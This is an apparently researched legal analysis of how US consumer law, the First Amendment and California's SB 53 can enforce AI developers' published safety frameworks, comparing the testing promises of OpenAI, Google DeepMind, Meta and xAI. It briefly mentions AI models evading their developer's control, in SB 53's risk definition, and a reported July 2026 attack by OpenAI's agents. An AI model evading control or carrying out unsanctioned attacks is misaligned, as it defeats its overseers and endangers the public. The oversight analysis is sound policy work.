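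This is much broader than the FTC's test for deception, which requires a statement to be material. Pieces's error rate would probably meet the FTC's test anyway, since hospitals were choosing software that could affect patients' care. The difference matters more for documents that few customers read, such as a chatbot developer's safety framework. The developer could tell the FTC that the framework affected nobody's decision to subscribe, but that argument would fail under the Texas reading.

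A judge may not accept Texas's reading. It would also expose companies to lawsuits over many documents, including research papers and blog posts not written to sell anything. A company sued over such a document could argue that it was contributing to a public debate rather than advertising a product, and that the First Amendment protects what it wrote. California has since sued OpenAI over safety claims.

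## Kasky v. Nike and X Corp. v. Bonta: free-speech limits on policing company statements

Nike made this free-speech argument in California more than twenty years ago, after an activist accused it of lying about the factories that made its shoes. It lost in the state's highest court. That ruling still guides when people in California can sue a company over how it describes its own practices, so it affects what an AI developer risks by publishing a safety framework. In 2024 X, formerly Twitter, won a First Amendment ruling against a California law that made platforms report on their moderation policies. This decision affects whether the state can require AI developers to publish safety frameworks.

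### Nike's account of its factories

In 1996 and 1997, news organizations reported that workers in the Asian factories that made Nike's products earned less than the local minimum wage, worked illegal overtime, suffered physical and sexual abuse, and handled toxic chemicals without proper protection. Nike replied, in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors, that the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage, received free meals and health care, and were safe from abuse. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike under the UCL and California's false advertising law, alleging that these statements were false. At the time, Californians could bring such a suit on behalf of the public without having lost money themselves.

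The main question in Kasky v. Nike was whether Nike's statements were commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less than other speech. A state may ban false or misleading commercial speech entirely, but it must tolerate some false statements in debates on public issues, because people would say less if they could be sued for every honest mistake. California's consumer laws do not require proof that a company knew its statement was false, so they could apply to Nike only if its statements were commercial.

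Two lower courts ruled for Nike. The California Supreme Court's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002) reversed them by 4 votes to 3. Justice Joyce Kennard, writing for the majority, set out a test for cases about consumer deception, with three elements:

- The speaker sells goods or services, or speaks for someone who does.
- The intended audience is customers, or people such as reporters and reviewers who are likely to influence customers.
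- The message contains statements of fact about the speaker's own business, products or services, and the speaker makes them to promote sales.

Nike met all three. It sent its letter to athletic directors, who are major buyers of sports shoes. It addressed its press releases to the general public, but Kasky had attached a letter to a newspaper in which Nike's director of communications urged people to remember, "during the shopping season", that Nike led the industry in improving factory conditions. Kennard also interpreted statements about a product to include statements about how a company makes it. For example, a grocer's advertisement that union workers picked its cherries is commercial speech, because some shoppers will buy the cherries for that reason.

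Nike argued that it was answering its critics in an international debate. Kennard replied that a company could still argue freely about globalization, or about how far American companies should be responsible for foreign factories, but had to be truthful about wages and conditions in its own factories, which it was well placed to check. She also doubted that liability for false statements would silence a company that had a profit motive to speak.

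The three dissenters thought this gave Nike's critics an unfair advantage. Justice Ming Chin pointed out that the critics had accused Nike of "slavery" with full First Amendment protection, while Nike risked a lawsuit for any factual mistake in its reply. Justice Janice Rogers Brown argued that Nike could not discuss foreign labor without discussing its own factories, because those factories were the public issue. She also thought the test could make nearly everything a corporation says commercial speech, since anything that improves its image adds to its value.

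Brown's objection seems too broad, since the test does not apply to a company's opinions. Chin's is stronger, particularly because the California laws also cover true statements that are likely to mislead. A company that fears such a suit might well publish less about its factories, and the public would learn less.

In *Nike, Inc. v. Kasky* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but then dismissed the case in one sentence. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the dismissal but acknowledged that the case raised "novel First Amendment questions" because Nike had mixed commercial speech with public debate. Justices Stephen Breyer, Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy dissented, as RCFP's *Supreme Court dismisses Nike commercial speech appeal* reports. According to MTSU's *Nike v. Kasky*, Breyer wanted to resolve the issue because of the lower court ruling's chilling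 effect on companies. Nike and Kasky later settled, so no court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

The California ruling therefore stands, and much of what AI developers write about their testing fits the court's description of commercial content. A developer that writes "we test every model for help with biological weapons before release" is making a factual claim about its own operations, and it knows better than anyone whether the claim is true. If it writes that governments should slow AI development, or that fears of AI are overblown, it is expressing an opinion on a public question, which consumer law cannot restrict. Frameworks mix both kinds of statement, often in the same paragraph, but Nike's letters did too, and the court still treated their factual claims as commercial speech.

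### Goals and boasts

A company can also defend itself by arguing that it never made a factual claim. Courts have accepted this argument most readily in suits by investors. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), investors sued after the company's chief executive, who had promoted its ethics code, resigned for violating it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Hewlett-Packard. It reasoned that a code of ethics is inherently aspirational because it sets out how employees ought to behave, so an employee's misconduct does not make it false.

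The health insurer Cigna won a similar case in New York. Investors had sued over its statements about ethics and Medicare compliance after it came to light that Cigna had broken Medicare rules. In the Second Circuit's *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019), Judge José Cabranes called such statements "banal and vague" and held that they "do not invite reasonable reliance". But a company can still be liable for claims it makes in a compliance document. According to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Holds That Issuers Alleged Statements Concerning Its Regulatory Compliance Efforts*, the court accepted that a company could be liable if it described its compliance mechanisms "in confident detail". The law firm Dorsey (2019) noted that Cigna had surrounded its statements with warnings about the many complex regulations it faced, which the judges took as a sign of caution.

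A federal trial court in New York later refused to read the Cigna ruling as exempting all codes of conduct, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings*.

Coca-Cola used the same defense in a consumer case. Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law over the company's statements about plastic. Some were specific, such as "Make 100% of our packaging recyclable globally by 2025" or its plan to help recycle, by 2030, a bottle or can for every one it sold. Others were vague, such as "We act in ways to create a more sustainable and better shared future." A trial judge dismissed the suit, partly because the statements were aspirational, but an appeals court reversed the dismissal.

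In *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024), the D.C. Court of Appeals revived a lawsuit over Coca-Cola's sustainability claims. Judge Joshua Deahl explained that a company that announces a goal also implies that it intends to take steps that could achieve it. Coca-Cola would not be liable merely for missing its 2025 target, but it could be liable if, as Earth Island alleged, it had never intended to do what the target required. It could also be liable for claiming to "act" sustainably now if it was not doing so.

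Coca-Cola called the vaguer statements puffery. Deahl accepted that nobody takes a diner's "World's Best Cup of Coffee" literally, but he would not assume that consumers ignore everything a company says about sustainability. Companies put considerable effort into looking environmentally friendly, which suggests that it works. He allowed that consumers might dismiss the statements as "vacuous corporate jargon", but left that question for trial. The court also rejected Coca-Cola's First Amendment defense at this stage because Earth Island had plausibly alleged misleading commercial speech.

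Cigna and Coca-Cola differ partly in wording. Cigna had affirmed that compliance was important, while Coca-Cola had named a percentage and a year and described what it was already doing. But the D.C. court also let the suit proceed over statements about as vague as Cigna's, and the law seems to explain that more than the wording does. Cigna's investors had to show a misstatement that a reasonable investor would rely on. The D.C. statute forbids even "innuendo and ambiguity" that tend to mislead consumers, whether or not anyone is actually misled.

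An AI developer's choice of verb greatly affects how easily its statement can be proved false. "We test every model before release" becomes false the first time the company releases an untested model. "We aim to test every model before release" is false only if the company did not really intend to, which would be hard to prove without internal emails or evidence that it had never hired anyone to run the tests. An investor suit based on "We take testing seriously" would probably fail, though a court like the one in D.C. might leave the question to a jury. Developers often add that the science of testing AI is immature. That may help them defend general statements, as Cigna's caution helped it, but it would hardly excuse falsely claiming to have run a test.

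### X and the compelled reports

Nike chose to write its letters, but California's Assembly Bill 587, enacted in 2022, required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and send the attorney general a report twice a year. Each company had to report whether its terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and, after an amendment, the distribution of controlled substances. It also had to include any definitions, describe its policies on each category, and give the number of posts it had flagged and acted on. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day.

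X sued in 2023. A federal trial judge refused to block the law, applying a lenient test for laws that make companies disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information. The test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising. The state can usually meet it by showing that the disclosure is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose. The judge thought the law only required platforms to report what their policies already said.

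In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision for the parts of the report that dealt with the listed categories. It held that these parts were probably not commercial speech, because they were not advertisements and the companies had no economic reason to write them. The law also required a company to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State" and so reveal its opinion on politically charged questions, such as whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation.

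California argued that it was only asking for transparency, and that a company without a policy on a subject could say so. The judges answered that the important question was "transparency into what?", since a state could not force a platform to reveal its managers' political affiliations merely because some users would like to know them before signing up.

Because the reports were not commercial speech, the law had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and the least restrictive means of achieving it. California did not argue that the law could pass this test. The judges thought the state could have informed consumers without making platforms define the categories, perhaps by asking only whether a platform moderated them. The court ordered a preliminary injunction against the category provisions. It did not decide whether the state could require platforms to disclose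 their terms of service and explain how they enforce them, and X had not appealed the duty to post those terms publicly.

### Whether the ruling reaches safety frameworks

SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge this requirement with much of X's argument. California chose the subject and defined "catastrophic risk", so a developer has to describe its work in the state's terms. People disagree politically about how dangerous AI is and which dangers deserve attention, and a developer that explains where it sets its thresholds is expressing a view on those questions. Like X's reports, a framework is not an advertisement. SB 53 is also stricter than the social media law in one respect, because a platform without a policy could say so, while a large frontier developer has to write a framework.

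California would have several answers. When a developer says it gives a model search tools and a hundred attempts at each question, it states a fact about product testing and reveals no political opinion. That statement is closer to the enforcement descriptions, on which the Ninth Circuit did not rule, than to a definition of hate speech. The court also distinguished the California reports from disclosures required by Texas and Florida, which covered moderation practices but not particular controversial categories. Two other appeals courts had applied the lenient test to those laws, although the Supreme Court later overturned their decisions on other grounds. SB 53 also concerns disasters, so the state could claim a much stronger purpose than helping people choose where to read the news.

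The law professor Goldman (2024) observed in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that the Ninth Circuit had departed from the Supreme Court's direction. In Goldman's view, the justices increasingly signal that all speech the government compels from companies is commercial and therefore subject to the lenient test. If the Supreme Court adopted that view, most objections to compelled frameworks would become much weaker.

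A court following X Corp. would probably let the state require a developer to describe its tests in its framework. A requirement to explain why the developer considers one level of risk acceptable and another not is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because that explanation is a judgment on a disputed question. Without it, readers could still learn what the company does, but would find it harder to tell whether the tests are adequate.

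The duty to follow a published framework is easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge than the duty to publish one. A state that fines a developer for skipping a test is mainly regulating conduct, although the developer could argue that the state is punishing it for breaking a promise it was forced to make.

Because SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework, a consumer suit over that framework could also be weaker. The dissenters in Kasky had argued that Nike's facts and opinions were "inextricably intertwined", which would have given all of its statements full protection. Kennard answered that no law had required Nike to combine them. A developer sued over its SB 53 framework could say that a law did require it to combine the facts of its testing with its judgments about catastrophic risk. It could add that it published the framework to comply with the law, not to promote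 sales, and a sales purpose is part of the third element of Kennard's test. Neither argument would protect a developer that voluntarily repeated the same claim in a product announcement.

### Who reads a safety framework

Even if consumer law can apply to a framework, a plaintiff must still show that the framework would mislead consumers about something that matters to them. A framework's likely readers are regulators, researchers and other developers rather than consumers, and readers who know the field are harder to mislead. An expert would notice, for example, that "we evaluate for biological risk" leaves out how many attempts the model had.

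The Nike ruling partly answers this objection, because its test counts reporters and reviewers as a commercial audience if they are likely to pass a message on to customers. Few subscribers will read a framework, but many may read a news story reporting that a company checks every model for dangerous abilities. Kennard also held that an advertisement aimed mainly at consumers remains commercial even if the company also hopes to influence lawmakers. Many frameworks are probably aimed at regulators first and customers second, and the ruling does not settle how to treat them.

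Coca-Cola's critics had a similar problem, since few people read a corporate sustainability report before buying a drink. The D.C. judges noted that Coca-Cola had linked to its report from its consumer website, and thought a curious customer could find the statements "through some casual Googling". To show that the statements mattered to consumers, Earth Island cited a survey in which 47% of consumers wanted to do business with environmentally conscious retailers. That was enough at the start of the case, but people who say they prefer green companies may not pay more for a drink or switch brands. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would need comparable evidence about safety testing, and at trial would need something better than a survey of general attitudes.

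The details of elicitation are the hardest part of a framework to fit into this theory. If a developer promised to give its model 100 attempts at each biology question and gave it 10, experts would care a great deal. But an ordinary subscriber who had heard only that the company "tests for biological weapons" would have the same impression either way, and would probably not cancel over the difference. If the developer had run no test at all, the subscriber's impression would be false, and a court could more easily believe that the falsehood mattered.

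A hospital or bank may have staff who understand the difference between 10 attempts and 100. A developer that sends its framework to such a buyer can hardly claim that it wrote the document only for regulators.

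## California's SB 53: the duty to follow a published framework

Under SB 53, a large AI developer breaks California law if it fails to follow its own safety framework, even if nobody read the framework or came to harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the statute, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Experts whom Newsom had asked for advice had warned that releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol "may not violate any existing laws", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a draft of the bill.

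The full set of duties applies only to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. When Newsom signed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press counted five such companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. New York and Illinois have since enacted comparable laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

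SB 53 frameworks cover only catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Only consumer law applies to a developer's promise to test its chatbot for racial bias or bad medical advice.

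### Three separate duties

The main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer must:

- publish a framework on its website that covers ten listed subjects;
- comply with that framework;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework.

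Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone develop biological weapons. The developer skips the test for one model, then states in the report it publishes at release that it followed its framework. The developer met its duty to publish, but it broke its duty to comply by skipping the test and its duty to be truthful by publishing the false statement.

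### What a framework has to cover

A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of these subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards based on those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
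- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
- managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models.

The statute sets no minimum for any of them. A developer must describe its approach to third-party testing, but could apparently write that it hires outside testers when it finds them useful. It must also describe its thresholds, but could set one so high that no model will reach it for years. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which summarized the final bill for senators, contrasted this approach with "dictating safety standards".

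SB 53 comes closest to setting a minimum standard for frameworks by defining them as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A page of general principles is arguably not a protocol. The attorney general could seek a penalty against a developer that published only such a page, because the statute penalizes failure to publish a "compliant document". It is unclear how much detail a protocol needs.

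The final text requires developers to disclose less about testing than earlier drafts did. The July 2025 draft would have made them describe "in specific detail" their testing procedures and how far outsiders could reproduce the results. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the bill required "an impractical level of detailed planning and documentation". The legislature later dropped both requirements, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists testing disclosure among the provisions removed.

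For example, one developer might write in its framework that it assesses biological capabilities "using appropriate evaluations" before each release, while another writes that it gives each model search tools and 100 attempts at every question. Both have probably met the duty to publish. If each then gives its next model no tools and 10 attempts, the second developer has clearly broken the law, but the state would have to argue that the first developer's evaluation was not "appropriate". SB 53 therefore makes a testing method binding once a developer includes it in the framework, but does not require the developer to include one.

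### Reports, changes and redactions

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The system card developers already publish with a new model can serve as this report.

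The July draft also required the report to disclose the developer's reasons for releasing the model, the limitations of its assessments, how much access outside testers had, and what constraints the developer placed on them. Under the final text, readers might learn that an outside firm tested a model without learning that it had only three days to do so.

A developer's account of its tests in a transparency report is subject to the duty to be truthful. The duty to comply covers only the framework, so the report does not require the developer to test later models the same way. If a system card truthfully reports that a model had 100 attempts at each question, the developer can still give the next model 10, unless its framework promised more.

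Companies don't have to publish transparency reports for models they use only internally. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets in writing. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, although the bill's July 2025 draft would have made developers publish the assessments on their websites. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law's definition of these incidents was too narrow to cover the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

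Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and may change them at any time. If a change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and the statute sets no standard for the justification. The FTC's order against Gateway Learning, by contrast, required the company to get customers' active agreement before applying new terms to information it had already collected from them.

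The 30 days leave it unclear which version of a framework binds a developer that has changed it but not yet published the change. Suppose a developer can't finish a promised test before a launch. It deletes the promise on Monday, launches on Tuesday and publishes the new framework four weeks later. It could argue that it complied with the framework as it stood on Tuesday. The attorney general could reply that a developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and that only the old version was public. The attorney general's reading seems better, because otherwise a developer could excuse any breach by first amending its framework in private. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. But if the developer had posted the weaker framework on Monday with its reasons, the launch would probably have been lawful.

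Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such provision, so the state would probably have to open an investigation and subpoena the text. Presumably the duty to comply covers redacted passages too, but outsiders could not tell whether a developer was following them.

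### The good-faith exception

The duty to be truthful has an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive's sincere belief that the company had run its tests would therefore not be enough if nobody had checked.

This exception covers only the subdivision on false statements. The duty to comply is in a different subdivision, which has no exception for honest mistakes. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to make 100 attempts at each test question, but a software error stops the test after 10 and nobody notices. The developer then reports that it followed its framework. If it had sensible checks in place, the exception probably protects the statement. But the developer still failed to comply with its framework, and its honesty could at most reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

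The drafting history somewhat supports this reading. The July draft required developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocols, but did not separately require them to "comply with" them. It also had no good-faith exception. The legislature later added both the "comply with" requirement and the exception, and applied the exception only to statements.

A court might still hesitate to penalize trivial lapses. It could read "comply" to mean substantial compliance, which the July draft would have required auditors to assess. But it would have little need for that reading, since it could impose a very small penalty for a trivial lapse.

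The harder cases will probably involve ambiguous wording. A developer may interpret a sentence in its framework in a way that a court later rejects. If that interpretation was reasonable, the exception might cover the developer's statement that it complied, but it would not cover the conduct itself. The state would therefore do better to charge the developer with breaching its framework than with making a false statement.

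One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the statute, guessed that it would be hard to prove in court that a statement was not made in good faith. Another worried that companies would avoid discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, where they don't have to say anything. That may happen to a small extent, but developers have a stronger reason to be cautious in the framework itself, because they must comply with it and good faith is no defense if they don't.

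### How the bill lost its audits

SB 53 is state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law, after SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, to be able to shut the model down completely, and to hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and created a state board to oversee developers. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of those models. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in a June 2025 report.

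Wiener rewrote SB 53 around that report. For a time the bill also required yearly independent audits, which the Assembly committee added in July to check developers' compliance. The committee's analysis compared developers assessing themselves to students grading their own exams. The audits would have started only in 2030 because few qualified auditors existed and the field lacked standards.

The auditors would have had access to the developer's materials and would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol. They would also have reported any place where the protocol was "not stated clearly enough" to determine compliance. Reporting unclear passages would have put some pressure on a developer that promised only "appropriate evaluations", though it would not have forced the developer to be more specific.

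The bill lost its audit requirement in the last weeks of the session. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it came out of another Assembly committee on August 29 in a weaker form and was amended again on September 5. Wiener's spokesperson said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. But when the newspaper asked why the bill was amended, Wiener's staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions". The shortage of auditors is a much better explanation for delaying the audits until 2030 than for removing them.

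The state therefore depends heavily on insiders to find out about a breach. SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the attorney general, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Employees who run capability tests would probably qualify, and they are the most likely to know that a model had 10 attempts instead of 100. The July draft also protected contractors and advisers, and barred developers from silencing outside firms that assess risks, but the final version dropped both protections.

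The attorney general's office expected to need eight staff positions for the new law, at a cost of about $2 million a year, and told legislators that it could not cover this without additional funding.

### Penalties and how to count violations

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, and a much smaller share of the biggest companies' revenue.

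Smaller frontier developers must follow some of the same rules, including the ban on false statements. But the penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that lied about its model's risks would owe no penalty under that section.

The San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million penalty for an event that harmed 50 people would come to $20,000 per person. The calculation fairly shows how small the figure is, but the penalty is for breaking one of the statute's duties, and victims could still sue under other laws. The newspaper also reported that the legislature had cut the maximum tenfold, from $10 million, but this is true only of repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger. The July draft already capped the penalty for a first violation of that kind at $1 million. It capped the penalty for an unknowing violation that created no such danger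 at $10,000, which a first offender could avoid by fixing the problem within 30 days. The final law dropped these tiers, so a developer that accidentally skips a test could in principle owe more than it would have under the draft.

The total depends on what counts as one violation, which the statute does not define. Suppose a developer promises four tests for each model, releases three models, and skips two of the tests each time. A court could find:

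- one violation, because the developer failed to comply with one framework ($1 million at most);
- three violations, one for each model ($3 million);
- six violations, one for each skipped test ($6 million).

If each model's transparency report also falsely stated that the developer had followed its framework, the state could add three more violations. Counting violations by model seems the most natural, because a developer assesses and reports on each model separately. Counting by day would produce far larger sums, but SB 53 does not expressly provide for daily penalties, as the FTC Act and California's social media law do.

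The penalty section also doesn't mention injunctions. The omission looks deliberate, because SB 53 does provide for them in retaliation cases. The attorney general would need another law to ask a court to stop a developer from releasing an untested model.

### Whether the UCL reaches the same conduct

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is the obvious candidate for enforcing this duty, because it allows injunctions and its "unlawful" prong covers violations of other statutes. If that prong covers SB 53, a developer that ignored its published framework would also violate the UCL. District attorneys could then seek penalties under the UCL, and private plaintiffs who had lost money or property could seek an injunction.

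The text of SB 53 supports this. Its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, and it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". The sentence that gives the attorney general sole authority covers only "a civil penalty described in this section", although the legislature could easily have given that office sole authority to enforce the whole act. The UCL already applies this way to websites that ignore their posted privacy policies.

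A developer would answer that the legislature chose one enforcer and one penalty, and that letting 58 county district attorneys sue as well would defeat that choice. The Assembly committee's analysis did describe the attorney general as the bill's enforcer. But California courts have generally let plaintiffs base claims on statutes they could not enforce directly, unless the legislature clearly meant to prevent it, so the state probably has the better argument. Private plaintiffs would face more resistance, and would also have to connect a loss of their own to a skipped test.

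Two lawsuits from November 2026 rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI, cites the UCL and the state's public nuisance law on its first page, but not the penalty section of SB 53. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They asked for an injunction, which SB 53 does not offer for breach of a framework.

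### What SB 53 makes unnecessary to prove

A regulator with a copy of the framework and evidence of a skipped test has most of what it needs to prove a violation of SB 53. The FTC would have to prove considerably more under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

| What the regulator must show | Section 5 (deception) | SB 53: failure to comply | SB 53: false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Yes | No | The statement must be false or misleading, but not necessarily to consumers |
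| The claim was material | Yes, to consumers' choices | No | Yes, but the statute does not specify to whom |
| Someone suffered harm | No | No | No |
| The company acted in bad faith | No | No | No, but a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt |
| An earlier order, before any penalty | Yes | No | No |

The duty to comply lets the state avoid the most serious obstacles it would face in using consumer law against a developer that skips a safety test. The state does not have to show that subscribers read the framework or would have cared about the difference between 10 attempts and 100. Nike's free-speech defense would do little for the developer, because its breach is skipping the test, not anything it said. The state does not need evidence that skipping the test was likely to injure anyone, which the FTC lacked in its unfairness charge against D-Link. Facebook paid nothing the first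 time it broke its privacy promises, but a large developer can owe up to $1 million the first time it fails to follow its framework.

Under SB 53, the attorney general must still prove what the framework required and what the testers did. If the framework promises "rigorous" testing, experts for each side will argue about rigor, as the Eleventh Circuit in LabMD expected experts to argue about reasonable security. The attorney general would have to win that argument before collecting any penalty.

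In some respects Section 5 is still the stronger law. It covers companies of every size and claims about every kind of risk. It has no exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so the FTC could act against a developer for a false claim that SB 53 excuses. The FTC can also put a company under a 20-year order with outside assessments every two years. Such an order could restore much of the independent checking that the legislature removed from SB 53.

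## The published frameworks: which statements about testing can be enforced

SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their own frameworks, so how much it demands of them depends on the wording. All five companies that the law covered when Newsom signed it have published a document on catastrophic risk, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have each issued a new one since the law took effect. The companies promise fairly firmly to test a model before they release it. They say much less about how hard their testers will try, and they promise almost nothing about outside evaluators.

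### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and identifies it as its SB 53 framework. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for most types of risk. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches tier 2 if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI can't ethically test this by asking novices to build a weapon, so it runs proxy tests. A proxy test might ask the model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier, then considers other evidence and makes a "holistic judgment".

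That judgment can make the company stricter than its scores require. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. But a judgment based on all the evidence is hard for a regulator to challenge, whether it is stricter or more lenient than the scores.

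Google and Meta published new versions of their frameworks in April. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company lists disasters it wants to prevent and asks whether a model could contribute to them. xAI's current framework (2026) took effect on June 30.

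| Company | What triggers stricter safeguards | How hard testers try | When they test | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tiers described in words | One round of elicitation shows only a "lower-bound" | Before deployment | OpenAI "may" consult them |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels, with earlier "alert thresholds" | Testers "seek to apply appropriate" tools and computing power | Before a new model's first external release, except low-risk releases | Google "may" involve them "where appropriate" |
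| Meta | A model could "substantially contribute" to a listed threat scenario | "Maximum elicitation in mind" | Before release, and before some limited trials with users | "When appropriate" |
| xAI | "Risk tiers", which xAI does not list | "State-of-the-art" evaluations | Before wider release, with a full assessment at least once a year | No stated role in testing models |

The companies have a decent reason for saying little about elicitation, the techniques for getting a model's best performance. These techniques keep changing, so a developer that committed to one could be legally bound to an outdated test within months. Meta gives roughly this reason for having no "fixed set of evaluations".

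A developer could promise a minimum amount of testing and still leave room for better methods. For example, it could promise at least 100 attempts at each question, with search tools, and more if the scores are still rising. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the AI evaluation organization METR wrote from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, has separate sections on whether the testing team is qualified and whether it has adequate resources. OpenAI and xAI set no minimum number of attempts, hours or staff in their frameworks.

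Meta partly compensates for the flexibility of its framework by promising that its report on each new model will explain how testers drew out the model's abilities, how much time and what resources they used, and how much access evaluators inside and outside the company had. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required every large developer to report some of this, but the legislature removed the requirement. Meta's promise is still binding because it is in the framework, which Meta has a duty to comply with. If Meta gave an outside firm only three days with a model and left that out of its report, the attorney general would have a fairly simple case, unless Meta had a legitimate reason to redact the detail.

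### Three promises in court

The companies make three kinds of statements about testing: specific promises, standards of effort, and descriptions hedged with words such as "may". One real example of each shows how much the attorney general's case would depend on the kind of statement.

Google makes a specific promise in its framework, writing that it conducts "a critical capability assessment prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. To prove a breach, the attorney general would need the release date and records showing that Google had not done the assessment by then, but would not need an expert witness or a victim. Google calls the document "a set of protocols" for severe risks, which closely matches SB 53's definition of a framework.

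The same document gives Google DeepMind two possible defenses. First, a footnote exempts low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the responsible group at Google has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Second, the promise covers only new models. Google decides whether a later version needs another assessment, and requires one only if the version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

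Suppose Google released a much stronger model as an update to an existing one, without a full assessment. The dispute would be about what Google believed. The state would have a good case if nobody at Google had considered the question, but a much weaker one if staff had considered it and reached a doubtful answer. The promise also covers only when Google tests, so an assessment that took one afternoon would satisfy it. To argue that the assessment was too thin, the state would have to rely on vaguer sentences.

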